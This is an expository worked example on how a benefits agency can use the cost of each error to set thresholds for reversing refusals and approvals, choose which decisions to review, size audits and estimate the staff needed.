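The agency values the harm of a wrong refusal at €3,000, because the applicant may fall behind with the rent. It values a wrong approval at €1,000, the average overpayment before a yearly check stops it. Changing any decision costs another €100. Reversing a correct refusal creates a wrong approval, and reversing a correct approval creates a wrong refusal, so the thresholds are:

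refusals: (1,000 + 100) / (3,000 + 1,000) = 27.5%

approvals: (3,000 + 100) / (1,000 + 3,000) = 77.5%

A reviewer should therefore reverse a refusal that has a 40% chance of being wrong, but not an approval with the same chance of error. The law may not allow that reversal if applicants have to prove that they qualify. In that case, the reviewer can still ask for more evidence when a refusal's chance of being wrong reaches 27.5%.

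The next step is to choose what triggers a review. A review takes half an hour and costs €20. Reviewers catch 80% of wrong decisions and mistakenly flag 5% of correct ones. If p is the share of wrong decisions in a group, reviewing that group and changing the flagged decisions is worthwhile when:

refusals: 0.8p × 2,900 > 0.05(1 − p) × 1,100 + 20

approvals: 0.8p × 900 > 0.05(1 − p) × 3,100 + 20

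Solving for p gives about 3.2% for refusals and 20% for approvals. An earlier audit found that 6% of refusals were wrong overall, with a rate of 15% among the 10,000 applicants with irregular incomes and 1.5% among the other 20,000. Only the first group's rate is above 3.2%, so the agency should review every refusal in that group automatically and rely on appeals and an audit for the second. If a refusal would end an existing payment, the agency should keep paying until the review is complete.

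Only 2% of approvals were wrong, far too few to justify reviewing them all. But 1,000 approvals a year conflict with another agency's records, and half of those are wrong. These conflicts can be used to select which approvals to review.

Reviewers then reverse 1,200 wrong refusals and 400 wrong approvals, but also 425 correct refusals and 25 correct approvals. A 15-minute phone call before each reversal could prevent some of these 450 mistakes. The 2,050 calls would cost €20,500 in staff time, which the agency would recover by avoiding 19 of the 425 mistaken approvals.

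For the audit, the agency draws random samples of 600 unreviewed refusals and 600 unreviewed approvals. If the auditors find nine errors among the refusals, the true error rate is probably between 0.7% and 2.8%, below the 3.2% that would justify reviewing them all. If they find 25 errors, the agency should look for the cause and start reviewing more refusals. The auditors also check 500 reviewed decisions, some upheld and some changed, to measure how well the reviewers are doing. They decide each case afresh, which takes an hour.

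| Task | Cases per year | Time per case | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review refusals with irregular incomes | 10,000 | 30 minutes | 5,000 |
| Review approvals that conflict with other records | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 500 |
| Phone applicants before changing a decision | 2,050 | 15 minutes | 513 |
| Audit unreviewed decisions | 1,200 | 1 hour | 1,200 |
| Audit reviewed decisions | 500 | 1 hour | 500 |
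| Total | | | 7,713 |

At 1,600 working hours a year, this takes about five full-time staff, not counting appeals. Reviewing all 100,000 decisions for half an hour each would take 31 staff.

The result depends on how much harm the agency thinks a wrong refusal does. If it valued both mistakes at €1,000, both thresholds would be 55%, and reviewing refusals would be worthwhile only in groups where at least 9.7% of them were wrong. The agency would still review applicants with irregular incomes, but a refusal with a 40% chance of being wrong would stand.
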